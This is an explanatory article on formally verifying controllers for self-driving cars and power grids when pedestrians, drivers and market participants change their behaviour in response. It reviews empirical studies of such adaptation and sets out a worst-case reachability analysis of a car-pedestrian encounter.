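# Verifying cyber-physical controllers when the people around them adapt

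## Controllers, environment models and people who respond

A cyber-physical system is a physical process that software controls, such as a self-driving car, an insulin pump, or a microgrid (a small local electricity network) that balances its own supply and demand. The controller is the software that reads the sensors and sets the actions. Because its mistakes can injure people, engineers try to verify it before deployment by proving mathematically that the system stays within stated limits, or that it leaves them with no more than a stated probability. Every such proof relies on a description of the controller's surroundings, which for cars and power networks include people. Pedestrians, other drivers and electricity customers are participants, meaning they act in those surroundings but are not under the controller's control. They also notice how the controller behaves, and may change their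 habits once it is in service. Deploying the controller can therefore make the description used in the proof false, even if it was accurate when engineers wrote it.

### The closed loop

At each step the sensors measure the state of the world, say the speed of a car and the position of a pedestrian at the kerb. The controller computes an action, such as braking. The car slows, the pedestrian sees it slow and moves, and the sensors measure again. Write x for the state, u for the controller's action and w for the participants' action. With perfect sensors, the loop is

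x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t)), where u(t) = C(x(t)) and w(t) = E(x(t)).

The function f describes the physics, C is the controller and E is the environment model, the formal description of everything outside the controller that the proof relies on. E may be random, or it may allow several possible moves without assigning them probabilities. A microgrid has the same loop with longer steps. The controller raises the evening price, households put off their washing, demand falls, and the controller sets the next price.

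A pedestrian who steps back because the car is not slowing is responding to the controller, and a good environment model E describes that response. The harder case is when E itself changes because the pedestrian has met this kind of car fifty times and knows what it will do.

### Safety and liveness

Engineers want the car never to collide and eventually to get through. The first requirement is a safety property and the second is a liveness property, a distinction that Alpern and Schneider (1985) put in its standard form in *Defining Liveness*. They treat an execution as an infinite sequence of states and a property as a set of such sequences. A safety property rules out some "bad thing", and any execution that violates it has an identifiable point after which no continuation can repair the damage. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen eventually, and any finite sequence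 of states can be continued in a way that satisfies it.

A finite log from the car can prove that a collision happened, but not that the car will never get through, because even after an hour's wait it might get through in the next second. Adding a deadline, as in "the car gets through within two minutes", makes the requirement a safety property, because a log can then show that the car missed the deadline.

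Safety and liveness also require different proofs. To prove safety, the engineer looks for a set of states that includes the starting state, excludes collisions, and has no step leading out of it. A liveness proof usually relies on a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever, such as the number of pedestrians still waiting to cross. People can invalidate either proof. A move that E omits may take the system outside the safe set, and a newcomer who joins the queue stops the count from falling.

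Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. It is unwise to prove only one of these for a car. A parked car is safe in that it never drives into anybody, but it makes no progress, and a car that always yields may make little more. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe how pedestrians can learn to assert priority every time, until the vehicle makes no progress.

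### What a verifier proves

In the account that Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, give of formal verification, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and answers yes or no. With a "no" it normally supplies a counterexample, an execution that breaks the property. With a "yes", some tools supply a certificate, an argument that others can check. The claim has the form

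C ∥ E ⊨ P,

which reads: controller C, running together with environment model E, satisfies property P. Where chance plays a part, the claim becomes a bound, such as "the probability that C ∥ E violates P is at most ε".

*Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that, for a control system, the environment model E represents the surroundings that close the loop, and engineers write it down to make their assumptions explicit. A car's certificate therefore guarantees that the car hits nobody only if pedestrians behave as E describes. A behavioural assumption is any such condition on people's conduct.

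Getting the environment model E right is the hard part. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) notes that classical verification relies on the designer to supply this model, and that a faithful and precise one may be difficult or even impossible to provide. Seshia and colleagues contrast device drivers, which have a well-defined interface with their environment, with a car in rush-hour traffic, where engineers may be unable even to list the relevant variables. Learning a model of human drivers from data can help, but the model is limited by the data and by the features the designer chose.

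ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, made such models, which it calls world models, the foundation of its £59m *Safeguarded AI* programme. The original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), argues that physical safety can't be specified without a mathematical model of the place of deployment, because harm occurs in the world and not in a program's outputs. Teams of people would audit the model, which would then serve as the "root of trust" for certification, and a proof would bound the probability of harm across an infinite family of plausible initial conditions. The programme planned to demonstrate this on systems such as electricity grids. In November 2025, Dalrymple's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explained that the agency had stopped selecting a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models would probably acquire most of the needed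 abilities anyway. Under the revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), the £18m meant for fine-tuning models goes to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. The programme also gave up on early international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind verified "gatekeepers", and turned to making society more resilient. Cybersecurity now comes first, with £22m for eight projects, and physical systems are to follow as the tools mature. ARIA has dropped a planned second call for cyber-physical applications but is letting existing projects finish. The programme keeps the world models, specifications and certificates, along with run-time checks that observations still fit the model and a design that adds a monitor and a backup controller to the main one.

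### Three readings of the environment

The notation C ∥ E ⊨ P does not specify what E represents, and that choice determines how useful the proof remains once people adapt.

In the simplest case, E is one fixed environment model, E₀, and the claim is C ∥ E₀ ⊨ P. A fixed model can still be random. For example, "a pedestrian steps out in 1% of passes" is fixed because the 1% stays the same whichever controller is on the road. The claim covers every execution that E₀ can produce, or their probabilities, and no other model. Engineers commonly estimate E₀ from traffic before the new controller arrived.

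A stronger claim ranges over a set 𝓔 of environment models:

for every E in 𝓔, C ∥ E ⊨ P.

Computer scientists have studied this problem as module checking, which, according to *Module checking of pushdown multi-agent systems* (2020), began as a way to verify systems whose environment nobody can determine in advance. To verify that "a collision never happens", it is enough to test the car against the most permissive pedestrian, one who might do anything at any moment, because a pedestrian with fewer options produces fewer executions. That test is not enough for the property "from every state, the car still has some way of getting through", which holds against the permissive pedestrian, who might choose to wait, but fails against one who never waits. *Enriched MU-Calculi Module Checking* (2008) therefore requires a check of the environments that remain after removing some of the pedestrian's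 options, as well as the most permissive one.

Human behaviour is an obvious candidate for this treatment. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, doubt that anyone can build a model of people that is both interpretable and highly accurate. They suggest giving each person a set of possible behaviours and verifying the system against all of them. This makes verification conservative, and Seshia and colleagues warn that a model that allows too many behaviours produces so many spurious failures that verification becomes useless. For example, if 𝓔 includes pedestrians who jump directly in front of a car, no car moving at a useful speed can pass.

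The remaining possibility is that E depends on C. Let R be the response map, the rule that gives participants' behaviour as a function of the deployed controller. Then E = R(C), and the claim is

C ∥ R(C) ⊨ P.

Once the engineers have chosen C, the response map determines E, so no quantifier ranges over E any more. But C now appears twice, so improving the controller also changes the environment it must handle. Suppose engineers observe pedestrians around human drivers, C₀, and so measure R(C₀). They then build C₁ and prove that C₁ ∥ R(C₀) ⊨ P. After deployment, the system on the street is C₁ ∥ R(C₁), which nobody has checked against P.

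A fixed model is the special case in which R(C) is the same for every controller C. A proof over a set 𝓔 covers adaptation without any knowledge of R, provided that R(C) lies in 𝓔. Worst-case methods are appealing largely because they need only this condition, but it also accounts for much of their difficulty, because 𝓔 must be large enough to include behaviour that people have not yet shown.

The closest published idea to the response map comes from machine learning. Perdomo and colleagues, in *Performative Prediction* (2020), studied predictions that alter the data they are about. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, survey the work that followed, in which a "distribution map" D(θ) gives the data that arise after someone deploys a model with parameters θ. In their navigation example, an app recommends the fastest road out of a concert,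 the crowd takes it, and it stops being the fastest, though no one acted maliciously. They also point out that the basic theory assumes the surroundings react to each model as if it were the first ever deployed. This limitation matters for controllers because pedestrians remember how earlier cars behaved. R(C) is best taken as the behaviour people settle into after enough experience of C, if they settle at all.

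### When stepping out begins to pay

This example and its numbers are invented. A car passes a pedestrian standing near its lane. The pedestrian gains 1 unit by stepping out at once instead of waiting, but loses 1,000 units in a collision. If the pedestrian steps out, the car fails to yield and hits them with probability q. The expected gain from stepping out is 1 − 1,000q, which is positive only when q is below 0.1%.

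Human drivers fail to yield 5% of the time, so a pedestrian who steps out in front of one loses 49 units on average. Distracted or careless people still do it in 1% of passes. Engineers put that 1% into E₀ and verify a car that fails to yield only 0.01% of the time. Stepping out in front of this car gains a pedestrian 0.9 units on average. Suppose people work this out and start stepping out in 60% of passes.

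| | Human drivers | Verified car, as E₀ describes people | Verified car, after people adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to yield, given a step-out | 5% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Pedestrian's expected gain from stepping out | −49 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Share of passes with a step-out | 1% | 1% | 60% |
| Collisions per million passes | 500 | 1 | 60 |

Risk per pass is the step-out rate multiplied by the failure rate, so it rises from 1 in a million to 60 in a million even though the sensors and code are unchanged. The guarantee "given a step-out, failure is at most 0.01%" can still hold, but the guarantee about the overall rate does not. If a regulator had set a limit between those two figures, the car would meet it in verification but exceed it in use. The car would still be far safer than the human drivers, who had 500 collisions. It would also have to stop for most of the pedestrians it meets, a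 liveness problem that the collision figures don't show.

Even the conditional guarantee depends on people. Let g be the distance between the car and the pedestrian when the pedestrian steps out, and let f(g) be the car's chance of failing at that gap. The 0.01% is an average of f(g) over the gaps in the engineers' model. The car's design determines f, but how often each gap occurs depends on pedestrians. A car that travels at speed v and brakes at rate b after a delay τ needs a distance of vτ + v²/2b to stop, and no software can shorten that distance once the pedestrian is in the road. If people come to trust the car and step out at shorter gaps, the average rises.

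A pedestrian who judged every gap perfectly would step out wherever f(g) was below 0.1%, ten times the certified figure. If pedestrians stepped out at that limit in 60% of passes, the risk would reach 600 in a million, slightly higher than with human drivers. Few people can tell 0.1% from 0.01% at the kerb, so this is an upper bound on the risk that careful self-interest could create, not a forecast.

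The example follows Adam Millard-Ball's reasoning. *Pedestrians may run rampant in a world of self-driving cars*, from UC Santa Cruz, describes a game-theoretic model in which a pedestrian weighs the time saved against the chance that the driver is distracted or drunk. A car that is certain to yield removes that deterrent. This is a model of incentives, so field evidence is needed to show whether people actually respond this way. Dalrymple and colleagues see the same problem with adaptation in road testing, because a million safe miles support a low failure rate only while other people drive as they did during the test, and drivers may become more aggressive around automated cars as they get used to them.

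### Adaptation, drift and a model that was wrong from the start

A 60% step-out rate where E₀ has 1% could have causes other than pedestrians adapting. The engineers may have surveyed traffic on quiet mornings and missed a true rate that was 60% all along. In that case E₀ was false before the car arrived, and a better survey of the old traffic would have exposed the error. Or a school may have opened beside the road, which is ordinary drift and would have raised the rate with human drivers too. Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, lists traffic density, visibility and social norms among the causes of drift, and points out that a common kind of probabilistic guarantee no longer holds once the deployment environment differs from the one that supplied the data.

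Adaptation means that the rate rose because of the controller. If people would not have changed had the old drivers stayed, the change is a policy-induced shift. Such a shift can happen without any bad intent. In *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025), it begins when engineers use their data to make a controller more cautious, and the agents around it react to the extra caution. Adaptation is strategic when participants choose their actions to serve a goal, given what they expect the controller to do. The pedestrian in the example acts strategically but does not want to harm the car.

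These causes are hard to distinguish using data alone, and several may operate at once. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, observe that standard drift detectors raise the same alarm whether or not the deployed model caused the change. Their method deliberately switches the predictions back and forth and tests whether the incoming data change with them. They tried it on synthetic and semi-synthetic data streams, where a deliberately wrong prediction hurts nobody. A car maker cannot have its cars yield at random to see what pedestrians do. It could introduce the new controller in some districts before others and compare the step-out rates, though people who walk in both kinds of district would make the comparison less clear.

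The right fix depends on why the model is wrong. If it was wrong from the start, engineers can correct it by observing more of the existing traffic. If the cause is ordinary drift, they need fresh data and a new proof from time to time. If people are adapting to the controller, fresh data may lead the engineers to change it, and the new controller will change how people behave again.

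## How people change their behaviour around automated systems

The pedestrian example assumed that people would adapt and by how much. Researchers and regulators have looked for this adaptation in drivers with better brakes, drivers whose cars steer for them, people who meet driverless cars on the street, and firms that sell electricity services. Some people relied on a protection, others took advantage of a machine that predictably gives way, and the firms profited from the rule used to measure them. Several studies found no change, and a few found that people became more careful.

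### Better brakes

Traffic psychologists were debating how drivers adapt to safety measures long before cars could drive themselves. They call this behavioural adaptation or risk compensation, which *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) describes as partly or completely offsetting a measure's intended effect. The strongest version, risk homeostasis theory, holds that drivers accept a certain level of risk and offset any protection that doesn't change that level. Aschenbrenner and Biehl tested the theory on anti-lock brakes, which keep the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard. In *Improved safety through improved technical measures*, they derived from it the prediction that the brakes would not reduce accidents in the long run, because drivers would become less cautious.

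In a Munich taxi fleet, taxis with anti-lock brakes had accidents at much the same rate as those with ordinary brakes. That fits the theory, but it could also happen if anti-lock brakes did little to prevent the kinds of accident taxis have in city traffic. Observers riding as passengers recorded riskier driving in the anti-lock taxis, which makes adaptation the more likely explanation.

By contrast, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, found that anti-lock brakes had no significant effect on speed, following distance, acceleration or lane changes. It gave drivers instrumented cars for two months, one month with anti-lock brakes and one without. A month may be too short, because somebody who rarely brakes hard has few chances to discover what the new brakes can do. A taxi driver presumably discovers it sooner.

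### Drivers and attention reminders

Partly automated cars steer and keep their distance from the car ahead, but the driver must still watch the road, so manufacturers add reminders for drivers who seem inattentive. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people new to such systems through four weeks with Tesla's Autopilot. MIT ran the study jointly with the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund. The car, a 2020 Model 3, measured turning force on the steering wheel as a sign of attention. If it detected none, it showed an icon and a flashing light, then added tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

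The drivers set off 3,858 reminders in 12,161 miles. From the first week to the fourth, the estimated rate of initial reminders rose from 262 to 331 per 1,000 miles, while the rate of escalated ones fell from 4.2 to 1.5. Drivers had learned how long they could look away before a reminder escalated. In the seconds around the initial reminders, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share spent looking off the road rose by 9. In both weeks, drivers with no hands on the wheel took 2.8 seconds to put one back, but by the fourth week they let go again about a second sooner after the reminder stopped. An engineer who counted only escalated reminders would have wrongly concluded that the drivers were becoming more attentive.

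The study had no comparison group with Autopilot but no reminders, so it can't separate the effect of learning about the reminders from that of growing comfortable with the car. The escalation figures also come from few events, 38 in the first week and 9 in the last, and one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts. The effect on crashes is unknown. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) points out that long lapses of attention are more dangerous than short ones, but short lapses can become so frequent that the attention between them is of little use.

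*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) used manual driving as a comparison. The researchers lent 29 people a Volvo S90 with a similar system, Pilot Assist, for four weeks each. Volvo's dealer updated the software twice during the project, so the researchers split the drivers into three groups. The table gives the share of time on limited-access roads that drivers spent on tasks needing their eyes and hands, such as using a phone or eating.

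| Group | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Hours of Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before both updates (10 drivers) | 12.1% | 16.8% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 1.0 |
| Between the updates (10 drivers) | 12.8% | 9.6% | 7.4% | 24.7% | 0.6 |
| After both updates (9 drivers) | 15.2% | 18.7% | 31.8% | 33.7% | 7.9 |

In the first two weeks, drivers in the first two groups were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. In the next two weeks they were more distracted with it, so a two-week trial would have found the opposite effect. These increases are uncertain because the 24.7% comes from about 36 minutes of driving, and the 95% interval for the first group's increase includes the possibility of no change. The third group was distracted about a third of the time from the start. Its members drove more on these roads,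 used the automation more, had newer software and attended a training session that emphasised the system's benefits. The study doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

IIHS (2024) reported that crash and insurance records offer little evidence that partial automation prevents collisions. Driver inattention may have cancelled out the benefit, or there may never have been much benefit. The design of the controller also seems to matter. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* describes a survey in which owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. These are stated intentions, which may differ from what drivers do on the road.

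### Pedestrians and a car that gives way

To exploit a car's caution, a pedestrian has to predict what the car will do, whereas a driver can come to rely on better brakes without predicting anyone's behaviour. Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, pointed out that existing analyses had ignored these strategic interactions. He modelled the crosswalk as a game of chicken, in which each side does best by going while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. Pedestrians usually give way to human drivers, even where pedestrians have priority. As Millard-Ball (2016) explained to planners in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a car that is sure to yield reverses this outcome only if speeds and sight lines leave it room to brake. Pedestrians can also gain by seeming unpredictable, because a cautious car slows down for someone it can't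 predict. Millard-Ball expected cars to travel more slowly in dense centres, and some trips to shift to walking and cycling, unless cities fenced off the pavement or stepped up enforcement against jaywalking.

Surveys have found similar results. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a questionnaire by Zhao and colleagues in which 493 people in Australia reported a significantly higher intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers, along with more trust and less perceived risk. It also cites a survey of 589 people in China, by Feng and colleagues, in which those who trusted automated vehicles more were more willing to cross. Both surveys measured stated intentions rather than actual crossing behaviour.

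Virtual reality lets researchers get closer to observing behaviour without endangering anyone. Al-Haideri, Farooq and Cherchi (2026), in *Assessment of Latent Pedestrian–Vehicle Interaction Risk Profiles at Midblock Crossing in VR*, analysed crossings by 249 people in Newcastle, England, and 109 in Toronto. Each participant completed 12 to 24 one-minute sessions. The researchers described each session by its closest encounter, measured by how soon the pedestrian and a vehicle would meet, and used a statistical model to sort the sessions into risk groups. In Newcastle, 43% of the sessions with only automated vehicles fell into the two riskiest groups, compared with 28% of those with only human-driven vehicles. A second measure of the margin gave 45% and 32%. In Toronto the differences were between 1 and 3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero, although the data are consistent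 with an increase of up to about 10 points. The measure can't show why a margin was small, since a pedestrian who trusts the car and one who misreads it may end up equally close.

People sometimes become more careful around automated systems. In *Occlusion-induced risk and interventions in pedestrian-autonomous truck interactions on multi-lane roads* (2026), 54 people in virtual reality crossed more cautiously when the nearest vehicle was an automated truck, which they also perceived as riskier. This extra caution weakened in rain, when the truck needed more room to brake. The truck also hid vehicles in the far lane, and caution towards the truck did little to reduce that danger. An engineer therefore could not assume that pedestrians who perceived the truck as risky would cross safely.

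Researchers have studied pedestrians on real streets using cars that only look driverless. *Human-Centered Design for Connected Automation* (2025) reviews work in which pedestrians usually stepped out in front of such a car without hesitation, but were more cautious if it drove aggressively. It also reports a 2020 study that detected no difference in how pedestrians treated fully automated and human-driven vehicles.

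Soni and Fox had 27 pedestrians play the game of chicken against a real automated vehicle, with 20 crossings each. They fitted a model in which pedestrians weigh a collision against lost time. In the best fit, pedestrians treated a collision as no worse than a 3-second delay, which is implausibly low. The law required a human operator with an emergency stop, and the operator used it three times. The pedestrians involved said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. The 3-second figure therefore describes people who expected the operator to protect them, and a verifier should not apply it to the open road.

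### Drivers and the effect of being told

Studies of motorists also conflict. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (2024) reviews findings that human drivers follow automated vehicles more closely than human-driven ones, and may merge abruptly in front of automated vehicles. In one study it covers, only drivers with an aggressive or moderate style became more aggressive. It also cites a dissenting view that drivers' behaviour depends more on their trust in the technology than on how the vehicle drives.

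*In the driver's mind* (2024) offers a possible explanation for the conflict. Its participants decided whether to overtake with a vehicle coming towards them, and they behaved the same whether that vehicle was automated or human-driven. They knew which kind it was, but nobody had told them how the automated one would behave. The paper compares this with earlier work on gaps in traffic. In two studies that gave participants information about the automated vehicle's behaviour, the participants accepted shorter gaps. Studies that gave no such information found no significant difference.

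The briefing may have created the effect by suggesting to participants how they ought to react. If so, adaptation is partly an artefact of the laboratory. Alternatively, the briefing may have done quickly what experience would have done slowly, and the null results describe people who had not yet learned anything about the car. In that case, an experiment with uninformed people understates how much people will adapt after a few years of robotaxis, and a single widely shared video might act as a briefing for a whole city.

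### Robotaxis in traffic

In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched 25,906 short recordings from the robotaxis of Waymo, a company owned by Alphabet, for moments when a human driver changed lanes into the space ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 such cut-ins in front of the Waymo and 3,172 in front of human drivers nearby. The median gap in front of the Waymo was 7.58 metres, about a fifth shorter than the 9.57 metres in front of human drivers. Most of the difference remained after matching for the speed of the vehicle behind, with gaps of 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

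Very close cut-ins, however, were less common in front of the Waymo, where 9.1% had gaps under 5 metres, against 14.4% in front of human drivers. Drivers who cut in on the Waymo were also typically moving faster than it was, by a median of 6.9 km/h, so the gap was usually widening, which makes a short gap less dangerous than it looks. The exact distances may be unreliable because the paper's median for the smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre, 12.1 metres, is larger than its median gap at entry, which should be impossible under its definitions.

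Alhuraish and colleagues consider two explanations, deliberate exploitation and an unconscious adjustment to a car that brakes reliably. They also acknowledge a third, that the Waymo keeps more distance from the vehicle ahead and so creates the space that drivers enter. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations. They also can't show that anybody changed, because they compare two kinds of target and don't follow drivers over time. Under all three explanations, verifying this car with a model of cut-ins taken from human traffic would be a mistake, because the model would be wrong for it. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend an extra buffer of at least 2 metres, but if the space the car leaves encourages drivers to cut in, a bigger buffer may lead more of them to do so.

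Some drivers say they exploit automated cars. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her* reports on a TikTok video in which a driver says Waymos wait so long at stop signs that she goes first even when it isn't her turn. This is one person's account, but it describes someone learning the cars' habits and changing her driving to take advantage of them.

Waymo has meanwhile made its cars less passive. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reported that the company had been making them "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. Waymo did not cite people taking advantage of its cars as the reason, though a car that everyone goes ahead of would disrupt traffic in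 this way. Bindley told NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) that when a Waymo and another car reached a four-way stop at the same time, the Waymo used to let the other go every time. Now, if the Waymo arrives first, it is more likely to take its turn. Waymo's own comparison still showed its cars having 91% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or worse than human drivers.

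SFist's *What Happens When the Waymo You're Riding In Gets Attacked* (2026) reports that, as of March 2026, Waymo's cars were still very cautious near crosswalks when pedestrians were nearby. But the Washington Post's Geoffrey Fowler, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Waymo Cars Usually Fail to Yield to Pedestrians at a Crosswalk*, filmed more than a dozen Waymos failing to yield at one marked crosswalk within a week, so pedestrians there could not rely on the cars always stopping.

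These reports mean that the controller and the people around it are both changing. People learn how one version behaves, and then a software update replaces it with no visible sign on the outside of the car. One man told Bindley he was surprised when a Waymo began accelerating as soon as he had walked past its front. For a while, the new controller C₂ may operate among people who still behave as they learned to around the old controller C₁, and neither R(C₁) nor R(C₂) describes that combination.

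### Profiting from a measurement rule

Autopilot's designers wanted drivers to pay attention, but the sensor measured turning force on the steering wheel, and drivers applied enough force to satisfy it. In electricity markets, the gap between what the operator measures and what it wants can be worth millions of dollars to the participants, which are firms with staff who read the rules.

Demand response programs pay customers to use less electricity when supply is short. Nobody can observe what a customer would otherwise have used, so the operator estimates this baseline from earlier consumption. Suppose a factory normally draws 10 megawatts. If it draws 15 while the operator is measuring the baseline and then goes back to 10, it appears to have saved 5 megawatts and collects payment for a reduction that never took place.

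The US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which regulates wholesale power markets, brought such a case against Rumford Paper, a mill in Maine that normally generated much of its own electricity. According to the commission, the mill ran its generator below its usual level and bought the difference from the grid while New England's grid operator set the baseline in 2007, then returned to normal and took the payments. Rumford settled in 2013, paying a $10 million penalty and giving back about $2.8 million. The commission pursued a second Maine mill, Lincoln Paper and Tissue, on similar grounds. Enforcement cases show that firms do this and that the sums are large, but not how common it is, because they include only firms the regulator noticed.

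A related strategy, inc-dec (increase-decrease) bidding, targets the payments grid operators make to relieve overloaded power lines. Many markets set one price for a large zone as if the lines inside it had no limits. When the resulting schedule would overload a line, the grid operator pays some generators beyond the bottleneck to increase output and arranges for others before it to reduce theirs. This correction is called redispatch.

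Suppose a power station on the exporting side of a transmission line spends €60 to produce a megawatt-hour, in a zone where the price is €50. It should stay off. But if its owner expects the line to be overloaded, and the operator to let generators there buy back their obligation to produce for €30, the owner can sell at €50, buy back at €30 and keep €20 without producing anything. The sale adds to the planned flow over the line, so the operator has to arrange more reductions. The owner can do this without any power over prices, but needs a reliable forecast of congestion. If the forecast is wrong, the station has to produce at a loss of €10. Generators used versions of this strategy in California around 2000. In 2009 the state moved to prices that vary by location, which removes most of the difference between the two prices.

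The direction of adaptation is much easier to predict here than on the street, because anyone can calculate the €20 from the rulebook, while there is nowhere to look up how much a pedestrian values three seconds.

### Speed, size and direction

A verifier who wants to cover adaptation needs limits on it, for instance to decide which behaviours belong in the set 𝓔. The adaptation times in the evidence range from days to years. A firm that has read the rules in advance can adapt on the first day of a measurement period. The Autopilot drivers adapted over a few weeks. Their rate of initial reminders rose only from 328 per 1,000 miles in the third week to 331 in the fourth, but escalations were still falling, and a month is too short to show that either had settled. The pedestrian experiments mostly capture a first encounter or a single series of crossings, so they provide little evidence of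 how people in a neighbourhood behave after two years.

Distraction with Pilot Assist roughly tripled in two of the three Volvo groups, Newcastle's riskiest sessions became about 50% more common, and cut-in gaps were a fifth shorter. Other studies found no change. None of these changes is close to the sixtyfold rise in the invented example, but no study followed pedestrians for years around a car that almost always yields. The studies also measured averages or fairly common behaviour, while a safety proof often depends on rare behaviour. The two can change in opposite directions, as in the Waymo data, where the typical gap was shorter but fewer gaps were under 5 metres.

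Small samples put a hard limit on what anyone can say about rare behaviour. If researchers observe n people chosen at random and none of them does a certain thing, then with 95% confidence the share of the population who would do it is at most

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If nobody in a study shows a habit, the study can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above a certain limit. That limit is 19% for the 14 Autopilot drivers, 10.5% for the 27 pedestrians who played chicken, and 1.2% for the 249 people in Newcastle. The true uncertainty is larger, because volunteers are not a random sample and repeated crossings by the same person add less information than crossings by new people would. Even the largest of these studies could have missed a habit as common as the 1% step-out rate that the engineers put into E₀.

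The direction in which people's behaviour will change is the hardest part to predict. Drivers of the same Volvo were at first more attentive than in manual driving and later less attentive, and pedestrians near automated trucks were more careful, but less so in the rain. An assumption that people can only become bolder, or can only depart slightly from their previous behaviour, would have failed in at least one of these studies. Where money is at stake and the rules are public, engineers can calculate which way the incentives will shift participants' behaviour. On the street, they have to allow for changes in either direction, and for some people becoming bolder while others become more careful.

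## Treating participants as worst-case adversaries

Because nobody can reliably predict how pedestrians will adapt, engineers can try to verify a controller without that prediction. In worst-case verification, they specify only what participants can do, such as how fast they can run, and prove that the controller stays safe whatever people do within those limits, even if they are trying to cause a collision. The proof therefore covers a pedestrian who has learned to exploit the car as well as one who has never seen it.

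### The game and its value

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a standard method for vehicles. It models the controller and the participant as players in a zero-sum game over a safety margin. For a car and a pedestrian, the margin ℓ(x) is the distance between them in state x, measured so that it is zero or negative when they collide. The controller chooses actions u to make the smallest margin over the next T seconds as large as possible, while the participant chooses actions w from an allowed set W to make it as small as possible. The value function V(T, x) is the smallest margin that results when both play perfectly from state x. If V(T, x) is positive, the car can avoid a collision for T seconds; otherwise, the participant can force one.

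A computer can find V by working backwards. With no time left, the value is the present margin, so V(0, x) = ℓ(x). For each extra step, Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, use a rule that amounts to

V(k+1, x) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(k, f(x, u, w)) }.

For each action the car could take, the computer finds the pedestrian's most damaging response, then picks the action whose worst outcome is least bad. It compares the result with the present margin and keeps the smaller number, because later actions cannot undo a collision now.

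As the time step shrinks, this rule becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs condition. Write F(x, u, w) for the rate at which the state changes, and ∇V for the gradient of V, which records how the value changes as the state moves in each direction. In the form that Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, use, the condition is

max{ ∂V/∂T − H, V − ℓ(x) } = 0, where H = max over u of min over w of ∇V · F(x, u, w).

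H is the rate at which the value changes when both players make their best moves. The condition means that at each state, either the margin is smallest now and V equals ℓ, or it will be smallest later and V changes at the rate H as the horizon T grows.

The participant moves second in this formula and knows what the controller has just done. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, call this an instantaneous informational advantage. A pedestrian who can't read the car's software could still happen to respond to the car's action in the worst possible way, so the proof has to cover that response.

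The states where V(T, x) is zero or negative form the backward reachable tube. From any of them, an adversary can force a collision within T seconds. From any state outside the tube, the controller has a safe reply to every allowed action, which is the u that achieves the maximum in H. *Safety Assurances for Human-Robot Interaction via Confidence-aware Game-theoretic Human Models* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes how to use this reply in the least restrictive way. The car's ordinary planner drives until the state reaches the edge of the tube, where the safety controller takes over.

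As with any proof over a set of environment models, engineers don't need to know the response map R, as long as people's actions stay within W. They can also change the planner without a new proof, because the safety controller overrides it at the edge of the tube.

### When the car can pass

The car in the invented example is 4.5 m long and drives at 10 m/s. It reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 5 m/s², so it travels 5 m before the brakes act and 10 m while braking, 15 m in all. The pedestrian stands 2 m from the lane and may run at up to 2.5 m/s, so they can reach the lane 0.8 s after they start.

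Let g be the distance from the front of the car to the pedestrian's path when the pedestrian starts. The car can avoid a collision by stopping before the path, which requires g to be at least 15 m, or by clearing the path before the pedestrian enters the lane 0.8 s later. The car travels 8 m in that time and is 4.5 m long, so it can clear the path only if g is at most 3.5 m. Between 3.5 m and 15 m, both options fail. At 10 m, for example, a braking car would stop 5 m past the path, and a car that holds its speed would still be 2 m short of the path when the pedestrian enters the lane.

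In general, let v be the speed, τ the reaction time, b the braking rate, L the car's length and A the pedestrian's arrival time. The car can stop if g ≥ vτ + v²/2b, and it can clear the path if g ≤ vA − L. Every distance is safe only if these two ranges meet, which requires

vA − L ≥ vτ + v²/2b.

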